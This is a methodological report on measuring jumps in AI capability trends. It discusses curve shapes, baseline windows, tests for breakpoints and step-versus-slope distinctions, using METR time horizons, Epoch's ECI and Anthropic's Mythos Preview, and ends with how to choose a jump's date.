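With enough adjustable constants, a curve can pass through any set of records. A quartic, which has terms up to the fourth power of time, has five constants, so one quartic passes exactly through the five scores from the start of this report (20, 24, 28, 32 and 48). Measured against that curve, the 12-point jump in 2025 disappears. But the curve predicts a score of 100 for 2026 and 224 for 2027, and the 2027 score is impossible because the test has only 100 tasks.

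Fitting the curve only to the scores before the suspected jump prevents this, but a quartic is still unusable. The slow benchmark from earlier had scores of 20, 24, 24, 30 and 32 before a model scored 44. A quartic through the first five predicts a score of 0 for the sixth January, because it fits every wobble in the scores as well as the trend. The model would then be 44 points above trend instead of 9.

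Statisticians deal with this by penalising each extra constant. In the small-sample version of the Akaike information criterion, a common score for comparing curves, the penalty is

2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of records and k is the number of estimated constants, counting the size of the scatter as one. With six records the penalty is 18 for a straight line and 48 for a quadratic. To win, the quadratic would have to make the summed squared distances from the curve about 150 times smaller. With five records its penalty involves dividing by zero, so the criterion can't justify even a slight bend.

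For series this short, choosing the curve's shape in advance is simpler. AI Impacts does this loosely by defaulting to a straight line or an exponential curve. For the time horizon, METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves using models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. A researcher can use an exponential curve for any later release without hindsight, because the comparison used no later data.

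More data might not settle the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's task results, including steady exponential growth and a version that accelerates. All four predict held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts diverge. The average forecast for reaching a one-month time horizon is September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with acceleration. That ten-month gap grows to more than two and a half years for a horizon of 125 years.

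The same analysis tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, like the one for warships. Fitting the curve to the data barely moved that date from the analyst's starting assumption. Using such a curve in an event rule would in effect mean setting the maximum size of a jump by assumption.

The shapes give similar values for past dates and diverge gradually afterward, so the choice between them matters most when a new record is far beyond the old one or comes long after it. For a model released a few weeks after the previous record, the length of the baseline window usually matters more than the shape.

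### Where the baseline window starts

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jumps of more than ten years when it treats the whole history as a single straight trend. When it divides the history into several straight trends, it finds four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-propelled vehicles.

Just before the second jet vehicle, in 1964, the record had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year. At that rate, a gain of 40 miles per hour equals 22 years of progress. A trend through the whole history is steeper because it includes earlier periods of faster growth, so the same gain equals fewer years. From 1964 to 1965, the record rose at a rate of 164 miles per hour a year, which makes the same gain equal to about three months of progress.

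A trend doesn't necessarily break when a new technology arrives. The first jet vehicle was neither ahead of the old trend nor, apparently, part of the faster stretch, so restarting the trend there would have put the break in the wrong place.

The start year also affects the result, even if the trend's shape stays the same. An exponential trend in tonnage from 1701 to 1859 puts HMS Warrior 76 years ahead of trend, close to AI Impacts' figure. Starting in 1804 reduces this to 42 years, and starting in 1839 reduces it to 26, because ships grew faster in the later decades.

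All these figures use AI Impacts' endpoint average. A line of best fit would draw on every record in the window, but it can credit a new model with part of the previous record's lead over the trend. Suppose the slow benchmark had stood at 36 instead of 32 before the model that scored 44. The endpoint method predicts 40 and puts the model 1.0 year ahead. The line of best fit passes below the 36, so it predicts only 38.2 and puts the model 1.5 years ahead.

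A list of separate events should therefore measure each gain from the previous record, as AI Impacts does. The rate of the earlier trend can still come from a fitted line, which makes the result less sensitive to an error in the first score.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3

METR's time horizon is a harder case, because the trend is steep and the record changes every few months. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 51 days later. In METR's estimates from January 2026, the first has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and the second 121 minutes. The gain is log₂(121/60) = 1.01 doublings, so

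days ahead of trend = 1.01 × doubling time − 51.

METR gives three doubling times, for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The last two rows of the table use endpoint averages from the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, which had horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Baseline | Doubling time | o3's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as published | 196 days | 148 days |
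| Since 2023, as published | 131 days | 81 days |
| Since 2024, as published | 89 days | 39 days |
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 174 days | 125 days |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | 117 days | 68 days |

o3 counts as an episode in only the first and fourth rows with a minimum of three months, and in none of them with a minimum of six.

METR calculated the published rates from data that include o3 and later models, so a backtest needs rates like those in the last two rows. Even with those rates, moving the window's start by eight months nearly halves o3's lead. The two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon, so the longer window includes a stretch of hardly any progress that the shorter one omits. This is a good reason to fix the window's length in advance rather than start it at a bend in the graph.

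Someone doing the calculation in April 2025 would have used different numbers again. METR's main estimate was then a doubling every seven months, and the two models had horizons of 56 and 94 minutes on its older set of tasks. Those figures put o3 108 days ahead. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had also suggested, based on only six data points, that the doubling time since 2024 was three to five months. At that rate, o3 would have been 17 to 63 days ahead.

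The published rates have kept changing. Poleg's chart of models released up to April 2026 gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further METR update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate puts o3 about 60 days ahead when applied to the same two scores. If the rule doesn't keep the baseline fixed, data from models released in 2026 can disqualify an episode from 2025.

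### How certain the lead is

The horizons are also uncertain. METR's 95% intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 74 to 201 minutes for o3. If the two errors were independent and the doubling time were exactly 131 days, the 95% range for o3's lead would run from 66 days behind trend to 229 days ahead.

METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller because the models' results are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would narrow the range to between 24 days behind and 186 days ahead, so we still couldn't be confident from these two measurements that o3 was ahead of trend. METR also writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. At a doubling time of 131 days, those margins equal 18 and 34 days of progress.

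Some errors affect single horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would move o3's lead by at most about two weeks. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The gain between two models would not change if both horizons rose by the same percentage, but if one model's horizon rose by 28% and its successor's by 47%, the successor would gain 26 days. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

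The baseline may also be a poor guide because some doublings are easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

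Both GPT-4 baselines in the table include this easy stretch, so their doubling times are probably too short for judging a gain from 60 minutes to 121. If so, o3's lead is larger than the table shows. A researcher could avoid the problem by measuring progress on Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale, though its unit is less intuitive.

### One developer or the whole field

The calculation above treats the whole field as one series because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came from different companies. Using a single developer's series can change the size of the jump for the same model. On METR's older set of tasks, which covered more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025. Anthropic's previous best was 122 minutes, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 56 days before Opus 4.5. The field's previous best was 173 minutes, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released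 five days before Opus 4.5.

With a doubling time of 165 days, as measured on the older task set since 2023, Opus 4.5 is 150 days ahead of the earlier trend in Anthropic's series and 117 days ahead in the field's. Sonnet 4.5 is a record only in Anthropic's series, because GPT-5 already had a horizon of 138 minutes. An indicator should use a company's own series to track that company's progress and the field's series to track what AI can do anywhere.

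The researcher also has to decide whether to count unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in a baseline period that began in March 2024. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models rules out that explanation.

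METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the baseline rate was 20% below normal, a gain equal to ten months of progress at that rate is only eight months at the normal rate. Outsiders can't easily check this with a different baseline, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### When one jump enters the next baseline

If a researcher includes an earlier jump in the baseline for judging later records, that jump raises the prior rate and makes the next one look smaller, as happened with the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

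Suppose a benchmark's yearly records are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the sixth is 40. The record had been rising by 2 points a year, so the sixth is five years ahead of trend. If the next two records are 42 and 54, there are two separate jumps. If they are 52 and 64, the record keeps rising by 12 points a year. The table gives the number of years ahead of trend under four ways of treating the sixth year.

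| Treatment of the jump | Separate jumps, year 8 | Faster progress, year 7 | Faster progress, year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it in | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Leave it out | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Restart the trend at once | 5.0 | No prior rate | 0 |
| Leave it out, and restart after two jumps in a row | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

With a three-year threshold, the rule misses the second of the two separate jumps if the baseline includes the first. Excluding every jump from the baseline lets the rule detect the second, but if progress has become permanently faster, the rule then adds a new episode every year. Restarting the baseline immediately after a jump avoids these repeated episodes, but year 7 then has only one earlier record on the new trend, so the rule can't measure it.

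The last row is close to AI Impacts' practice. When a faster growth mode seems to have begun, the group generally starts a new trend at the third point. It expects much faster progress after two jumps in a row, but not after one. However, it doesn't routinely remove an isolated jump from the average, so it would usually handle two separate jumps as in the first row.

Waiting for a third point works less well when records come close together. Three AI developers could each set a record within a month, and the trend would restart before anyone could tell whether the faster pace would last. A rule for AI should probably also require the faster pace to last a minimum time, perhaps six months. Deciding whether the change in rate was lasting requires comparing the slopes before and after a breakpoint.

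Leaving jumps out of the baseline also makes the list sensitive to small errors near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark again rises by 2 points a year, but gains 7.8 points in the sixth year and 8.2 in the eighth. The first gain is 2.9 years ahead, just under the threshold of three, so it stays in the baseline. This raises the prior rate to about 3 points a year, so the second gain is only 1.8 years ahead. If the first gain had been 8.2 points, it would have been 3.1 years ahead and the rule would have excluded it, leaving the second gain 3.1 years ahead as well. A difference of 0.4 points in one score therefore changes the number of episodes from none to two.

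A median avoids this cliff. With yearly records, the researcher can use the median of the last five gains as the prior rate. One large gain barely affects it, whether or not that gain passed the threshold. If progress becomes permanently faster, the median switches to the new rate after three fast years. When records come at irregular intervals, the researcher can use the median of the slopes between every pair of records in the window, which has a similar effect.

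Whatever the rate, the expected score has to start from the latest record, not from the old trend line. Take the five scores from the start of this report, which rose by 4 points a year before jumping to 48, and suppose a new model scores 49 in 2026. The old line reaches 40 that year, so the model would seem more than two years ahead, although it gained only one point. Starting from 48, the expected score is 52, which puts the model nine months behind.

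Restarting the trend late can also add many episodes to a real series. In AI Impacts' data, the flight airspeed record has only one jump of more than ten years, the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. Growth then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. If new records had come every two years and a researcher had kept the old rate, each record would have been 14 years ahead of trend. An indicator that stayed on alert after 1956 would have scored a hit every time.

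## Telling a one-time step from a faster rate

Whether to restart the trend after a jump depends on what progress does next. If it goes back to its old rate, the jump was a level step, a one-time gain. If it stays faster, there was a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. One equation has a term for each:

y(t) = a + b × t + c × S(t) + d × H(t)

Here y(t) is the record t years after the series begins, a is the starting score, and b is the yearly rate of progress before the breakpoint T, when the change happens. S(t) is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards, so c is the size of the level step. H(t) is 0 up to T and then equals t − T, so d is the increase in the yearly rate. The slope ratio is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, or (b + d) / b.

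On a graph, a level step looks like two parallel lines, with the later one higher. A slope change looks like a single line that bends upwards without a gap. A series can also have both, in which case the later line starts higher and is steeper.

The invented scores from the start of this report (20, 24, 28, 32 and 48) rose by 4 points a year until January 2024. The table shows four ways they could continue, with the breakpoint at that date.

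| What happened | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level step (c = 12, d = 0) | 32 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| Slope change (c = 0, d = 12) | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| Both (c = 6, d = 6) | 32 | 48 | 58 | 68 | 78 |
| Temporary lead | 32 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

In January 2025 the score is 12 points above the old trend, so we know only that c + d = 12. No statistical method can separate c from d, because there is one number and two unknowns. The 2026 score gives us a second number, c + 2d. If that score is 58, which is 18 points above the old trend, then c and d must both be 6. In the last row, the 2025 model only arrived early, and the old trend reaches its score in 2028.

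The label can also change more than once. Suppose the 2026 score is 64, so that the slope seems to have increased, and the 2027 score is 68. Progress is then back to 4 points a year, and two steps of 12 points describe the series better than one slope change. A list of episodes compiled in 2026 would include one slope change, while a list compiled in 2027 would include two steps, even though no scores had been corrected. Each list therefore has to include the date of its latest score.

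### Searching for the breakpoint

Researchers usually don't know the break date T in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. This makes an apparent break much easier to find. Even if the underlying trend is steady, noise will make the points after some date rise a little faster than the points before it, and the search will find that date.

Econometricians have worked out how much stricter the test must be when the researcher searches the data for the break date. A common test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood (a measure of fit) from allowing a break. If the researcher fixed the date beforehand and only one coefficient may change, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Donald Andrews's *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993) shows that the threshold rises to nearly 9 after a search through the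 middle 70% of the data. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998) extends the theory to several unknown breaks. These methods rely on long series, and Andrews's thresholds assume that the data have no trend, so they are only a rough guide for AI records.

The equation above has six unknowns, counting the breakpoint and the size of the scatter, but one AI series in this section has only 17 records and the other has about nine. Allowing a second break would leave very little data to test it with.

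### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI reports that progress on the ECI sped up by about 90% around April 2024. It scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 breakpoints, none in the first or last tenth of the dates, and fitted two lines that meet at each one. The best fit put the breakpoint on 8 April 2024, with a rate of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85.

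To see how firm this was, Epoch AI drew 2,000 new samples from its data, with repeats, and refitted the lines.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the date is 17 months wide, which is a problem for a backtest. An indicator that gave an alarm in November 2023 would be five months early by the best estimate but eight months late by the earliest date in the interval.

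Epoch AI compared the bent line with a single straight one using the Akaike information criterion and found the bent line 13.5 times better supported. But it used the ordinary version of the criterion. The small-sample version, which matters with only 17 points, reduces the ratio to about 2.2 when the scatter is counted as a fitted constant, as in the previous section. The gain in twice the log-likelihood was 9.2, which would be decisive if the date of the bend had been fixed in advance but is close to Andrews's threshold for a date found by searching. The acceleration is therefore likely, but this test supports it less strongly than the ratio of 13.5 suggests.

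The fit also can't distinguish a one-time step from a faster rate. Requiring the two lines to meet sets the step term, c, to zero, so any one-time gain shows up as a faster rate. Epoch AI's scores suggest there was such a gain. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro held the record in May 2024 with 132.3, and o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), reached 142.3 in December. At the old rate, those 10 points would have taken more than 14 months instead of seven. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by 12.7 points a year. With that as the new rate, the slope ratio is about 1.5, and part of the acceleration is a one-time step.

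The earlier half of the series isn't very straight either. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by less than one point in the following year. Judging by those scores, April 2024 looks partly like the end of a pause. But the scores from before GPT-4 have very wide intervals, and Epoch AI found that leaving out models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions.

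### How soon anyone could notice

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly this kind of method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted two lines, searching for the breakpoint between them. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. When every model accelerated and the noise was moderate, they detected a doubling of the rate of improvement within two to three months.

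Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

Ho and colleagues then generated data with no acceleration, and the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average (range 14% to 54%). Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the odds of one by a factor of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. They call their procedure ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases to investigate. On real data it gave a slope ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

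Two to three months also seems optimistic for real records. Since April 2024 the ECI record has changed hands or risen less than twice a quarter, so a judgment after three months would be based on one or two models. By then, an acceleration from 8 to 16 points a year would have added 2 extra points, which is less than the error on many frontier scores.

### Both at once

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for a one-time step as well as a change in rate. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code with five attempts and no outside tools. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This guards against overfitting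 better than fitting the whole series at once, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly.

On the first three measures, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so both c and d were positive. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, and the researchers say they can't determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, though the data included only about a year before reasoning models.

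Fitting two lines relies on hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have known to start a new line for reasoning models in September. That doesn't matter much for labelling a past event, but it does matter for any claim that the bend was predictable. The three measures that accelerated also lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so the change may not extend to other skills.

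A list of jumps would therefore include both a probable slope change and a probable step within the same few months of 2024. The step is easier to date because it is tied to particular models.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The same question came up when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model tracks progress on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Anthropic builds the AECI largely from internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Anthropic took each model's best configuration, dropped models that didn't beat their predecessors, and fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it. It used each of the three preceding models in turn as the breakpoint and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

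The lowest ratio comes from a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, where the rate rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. The highest comes from one at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The line after the second breakpoint covers only two models and two months, so its slope is a single gain divided by a short time.

A one-time step would produce just such a range. If a model lands c points above a trend with rate b, and the breakpoint is Δ years earlier, the line between them gives

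slope ratio = 1 + c / (b × Δ).

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. With those figures, the formula gives a slope ratio of 2.2 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 with it at Opus 4.6, fairly close to Anthropic's own results. An acceleration that began in February would also give a higher ratio for the later breakpoint, so the range isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

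The slope ratio is a poor measure of a jump's size because it depends heavily on the date used. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. If that version had scored the same as the later one, using the 24 February date would make the slope ratio about 11. The lead over the trend would change much less, from 5.1 months to 6.5.

### Five months, six months or nearly nine

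The lead of 5.1 months is 5.8 / 13.6 of a year. Other calculations give larger figures for the same event. Anthropic's graph shows a rise of roughly 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which equals about six months of progress at 15.7 points a year. Multiplying the two months that passed by the slope ratio of 4.3 gives 8.6 months.

Both figures count all the progress made in the two months, including the two months' worth expected under the old trend. Subtracting that expected progress leaves leads of about four and 6.6 months. The 6.6-month figure also depends on a line through two models, so four to five months is a more reliable range. With a lead in that range, Mythos Preview would miss a six-month minimum for general capability, although it passed on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

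Mythos Preview's lead over the whole field was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists public ECI scores of 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for an OpenAI model released on 5 March. If an AECI point were equal to a public ECI point, which nobody has established, Mythos Preview's 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 would put it at 164, 4 points above the OpenAI model. The field's trend would have added about one point in the month between the two models, so the lead would be a little over two months.

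Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale more carefully and also got a less impressive result than Anthropic's graph shows. He used a language model for the conversion, and at least one older score on his graph doesn't match the public one, so his result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Even so, Anthropic had been behind the field's record, so part of a jump in its own series was catching up.

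### How Anthropic checked the bend

In the first of two kinds of check, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the slope ratio, to see whether a few of them were responsible for the bend. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under these removals, but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The finding that there was a bend therefore seems more robust than any particular estimate of its size.

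The second was a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release, Anthropic refitted the whole index using only the data available on that date and checked whether that model would also have seemed to break the trend. This is a good test because the newest model is always the last point on the trend line and often has the least certain score. If every release had looked like an acceleration when it came out, Mythos Preview's apparent acceleration would not be unusual.

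Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this exercise, and the history is too short to estimate one precisely. The old trend had eight models. If fitting a line requires at least three earlier models, only the last five can be tested. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 45%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none of the five looked like a break.

Neither check fully addresses what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the selection of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic kept the benchmarks it regularly tracks to avoid choosing them to suit the result, but acknowledges that this is itself a selection. Its error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on which of these benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with benchmarks Anthropic never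 used.

An outside list can reduce this problem by requiring the jump to appear on a second index with different benchmarks. Requiring the same slope ratio on both indexes would be too strict, for the reasons above.

### Back on the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, which is less than a month of progress and within the usual scatter. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi concludes that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model, and adds that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it.

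That would make it a level step, because a company that moves to a larger model gains once and then improves at the old rate unless it keeps increasing the size faster than before. Anthropic offers another explanation, also compatible with a step. After interviewing the people involved, it attributes the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers, made without significant help from AI. It doesn't publish the details, and it says it doesn't know whether the new slope will continue.

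Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for a step than it seems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the new model fell short of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so it doesn't belong in the record series, and Anthropic's slope-ratio calculation ignores it. Its score mainly shows that Opus models were still improving at the old rate. Mythos Preview may also have come too late to speed up much of the work on Opus 4.7, since Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview only 51 days before Opus 4.7 came out.

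After a step, the record series can't show a return to the old trend for some time. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would not reach Mythos Preview's score until about 10 September 2026. Before then, any Anthropic model that set a new record had to score above the old trend, because the existing record was already above it. A researcher who looked only at records in those months could easily conclude that the faster rate was continuing.

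Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so it adds nothing to the record series either. In June the company released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the second with additional safeguards for general use. If this model scored even slightly higher than Mythos Preview, it was at least 3.4 points above the old trend. That alone would not have distinguished a one-time step from a temporary lead, because after a step the model should be about 5.8 points above the trend, while a temporary lead could have shrunk to as little as 3.4. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

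For more than three months, the public sequence was one large gain, two smaller models that set no records, a new large model, and then another smaller model that set no records. A researcher could reasonably have labelled Mythos Preview a one-time step throughout that period.

### The longer view from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests a faster rate. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, the assessment found that AECI scores for released and internal models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

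We can roughly check whether the Mythos Preview step could account for this. If progress continued at 15 points a year from October 2025 to October 2026, with one added step of 5.8 points, the total gain would be 20.8 points, well short of 29. A line of best fit can exaggerate a step, but if the models are evenly spaced over the year, the step can raise the line's slope by at most 1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7 points a year. The slope would then be 23.7 points a year, for a slope ratio of about 1.6.

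One step of that size therefore doesn't explain METR's best estimate, though it is just inside METR's interval. Either the rate also increased lastingly, or there were further steps. A company that makes a similar step every few months in practice has a faster rate of progress.

The bend doesn't fit the released models perfectly. If the rate had risen by 14 points a year in October 2025, Opus 4.6 should have been about 5 points above the old trend in February and Mythos Preview about 7 in April. Mythos Preview was close to its expected position, but Opus 4.6 was roughly on the old trend. The released models suggest a sudden gain between February and April, while METR's longer series suggests that faster progress continued afterward.

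Adding other companies' models to METR's calculation reduces the slope ratio to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR gives two interpretations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case some of its acceleration was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make their old scores too high and 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

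On this evidence, Mythos Preview is best described as a step of about five months, either at the start of or during a period of faster progress at Anthropic. For Anthropic's models, I would put more weight on the faster rate than on the step, because the evidence for it covers more models and a longer time. The evidence does not firmly establish either one for the whole field.

### Waiting before choosing a label

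Even a confirmed bend is ambiguous. Globaia reports that three writers at the publication Scheme argue that METR's data fit two accounts equally well. In one, Anthropic's rate of progress rose once and then stayed at the new level. In the other, each gain speeds up the next, so the rate keeps rising. Telling these accounts apart is like telling a step from a bend, but in the rate instead of the score, and it takes longer because it requires several estimates of the rate.

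On the ECI, the acceleration of 2024 added about 7 points a year to the rate of progress, and a frontier model's score can easily be wrong by 3 or 4 points. The extra progress from an acceleration of that size therefore takes roughly six months to exceed the error in one score. Two later records, at least six months after the jump, seem a reasonable minimum for labeling it a one-time step or a faster rate. Until then, the episode should stay on the list as undecided.

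A researcher can record the size of a jump immediately, in months ahead of the old trend, because that lead is the same on the day of the jump whether a step or a slope change caused it. The researcher can add the label later. If the jump turns out to be a slope change, the researcher should count it once in the list, restart the trend, and give a range of dates for the breakpoint.

The newest record on the public index is Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia gives an ECI score of 174 in November 2026. Globaia leaves open whether that jump is a one-time step or the start of a faster rate. Under the six-month rule, nobody could label it before May 2027.

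## Choosing the date of a jump

Researchers can list a jump before they know whether it is a level step or a slope change, but they need a date for it before they can score an alarm against it. Most AI models have several possible dates because outsiders learn about a new capability in stages. The table lists these dates in their usual order.

| Date | What it is evidence of | Who could know then |
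|---|---|---|
| Training finished | The model exists | The developer's project team |
| First internal use | Staff can use the model in their own work | The developer's staff |
| Results announced | The developer claims a score | Anyone |
| Limited release | Some outsiders can check the claim | Chosen customers or partners |
| General release | Any customer can use the model | Anyone |
| Independent evaluation | Someone else has measured the model | The evaluator, then anyone who reads the result |
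| Database entry | A compiler has noticed the model | Users of the database |

The order can vary. People were using GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it, and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

### GPT-4 before its announcement

OpenAI published GPT-4's results on 14 March 2023 and gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access to the model the same day. The model had finished training in August 2022, according to the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). That was 195 to 225 days before the release, depending on the day in August.

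An early version of GPT-4 also reached the public before the announcement. *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (Virtualization Review, 2023) quotes Microsoft's confirmation that the preview of its new Bing search engine had run on GPT-4 for five weeks, which means since about 7 February. Morris (2023), in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, dates the confirmation to Wednesday 15 March, but Virtualization Review had reported it on Tuesday 14 March. Until then, Bing's users had a much more capable model without any confirmation of what it was.

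The date training finished also depends on which stage of training is meant. OpenAI's *GPT-4* describes six months of further work to make the model more truthful and less willing to give harmful answers. This work did not improve its exam results, which came mainly from the original training. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the original model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the gain came from the later work. August 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for a jump in exam scores but too early for one on TruthfulQA. A jump on a test with images would have a later release date than either, because the public couldn't give GPT-4 images in March 2023.

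### o1 and the two versions of o3

OpenAI published scores for o1 before it released the model. On 12 September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, but that day the company released only an early version, o1-preview. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) included results for the next update, which it described as still in development.

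The full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December, 84 days after its scores were published (VentureBeat, 2024). Developers got it on 17 December. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024) reports that access was at first limited to those who had held an account for at least a month and were spending at least $1,000 a month. The Decoder describes the developers' version as an updated model, named o1-2024-12-17. An evaluator who tested o1 through the developer interface therefore measured a later version than the one ChatGPT subscribers first received.

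Epoch AI's *o1-preview* ranks this early version of o1 second among the models available at its release, so it set no record on the ECI. If the event rule uses release dates, o1's jump on that index falls in December, when the full version was released.

OpenAI previewed o3 on the last of twelve daily announcements. Digital Trends' *Here's everything OpenAI announced in the past 12 days* dates the first to 5 December 2024, so counting weekdays puts the preview on 20 December. AI News reports that safety researchers could apply for early access from that same day. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the preview.

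OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the o3 of December. ARC Prize tested both on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The December model scored 75.7% within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. The settings differed, so the gap in scores partly reflects how much computing each model used.

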